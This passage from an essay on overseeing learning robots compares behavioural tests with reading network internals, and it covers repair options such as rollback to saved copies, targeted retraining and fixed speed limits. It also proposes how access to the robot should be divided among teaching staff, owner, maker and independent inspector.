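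| "It never drives faster than 0.3 metres a second." | A fixed limit in front of the motors, which engineers can inspect and test |
| "This attempt is about to fail." | A monitor using both actions and activations |
| "Nothing unusual will make it enter a bedroom." | Outside tests of known risks, plus a search inside for unknown ones |

Outside tests are enough when the claim is about behaviour, the conditions are known and a failure during the test is acceptable. They also stay meaningful when the maker replaces the whole network. Reading the network becomes worthwhile when testers have run out of plausible rules to test, when they need a warning before a failure happens, or when two robots pass the same tests but only one fails at work and someone has to find out why.

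Whatever a reader finds inside the robot should lead to another outside test. If a feature suggests that the robot recognises bedrooms by their carpets, the tester can put a carpet in the corridor. If the robot still behaves normally there, it may have the feature but not use it. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence, because the reader may have looked in the wrong layer. Reading the robot's internals can make the last claim in the table more plausible, but no method described here can prove it.

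If a test confirms a fault, the maker should first look for a saved copy without it. Restoring that copy also writes to the robot's memory, but it brings back a complete state that the robot reached by learning. Nobody has to tune individual parts, so Weng's argument against surgery hardly applies.

If every copy has the fault, the robot probably lacks some experience, and the maker should teach or retrain it. Reading the network can help limit the side effects of that training. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a way to identify which of the network's attention heads, the components that select and combine information, matter for a task. The method then trains only those heads, and the demonstrations still determine how they change. Weng might object to identifying the heads, though this is much less intrusive than setting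 the network's values by hand.

A direct edit is best kept for experiments on a copy or for a temporary repair during retraining. Either way, it needs a fresh test that includes tasks the robot could already do. Where someone could get hurt, a fixed limit outside the network is the better temporary repair, because later lessons can't change it.

### Access for owner, maker and inspector

The participants in Oudeyer's newsletter had different people in mind when writing about access. Tapus wanted an engineer to open the robot, Demiris wrote about experienced hospital staff, and Lopes relied on a therapist's judgement. A therapist can see that a robot is pushing a patient too hard but usually can't interpret its activations, while an engineer may be able to interpret them without knowing how much the patient can tolerate. It therefore makes sense to divide access by what each person has to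 decide.

| Role | What they need to see | What they need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who teach the robot | Its behaviour, its alarms and the log of lessons | Its behaviour, through lessons and a stop button |
| Owner | Test results, the log and a list of saved copies | Which copy runs, including the right to demand a rollback or refuse an update |
| Maker | All learned contents | Copies of the learned state, which go into the robot only after passing tests |
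| Independent inspector | A frozen copy and the maker's test records | A private copy for experiments, never the working robot |

The owner doesn't need to understand the activations, but needs a contract that guarantees the rights in the table. Without that contract, the maker could delete the only fault-free copy, or install an update the day after the owner's staff finish testing.

The inspector needs permission to change the robot's activations as well as read them, though only in a private copy. A probe can show that the robot represents a person in its path. To find out whether that representation affects braking, the inspector has to change the activations and see whether the simulated robot still stops. An inspector with read-only access would have to rely on the maker for that evidence, and the maker has an interest in the result.

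The inspector must also be sure that the copy matches the robot in the care home. A computer can check this by calculating a fingerprint of the copy and another of the robot's memory. A fingerprint is a short code that almost certainly changes if any stored number does. If the two codes match, the findings apply to that robot. With a robot like SAIL, the codes would differ after the first new lesson, so the inspector and the maker have to agree in advance how much the robot may learn before the next inspection.
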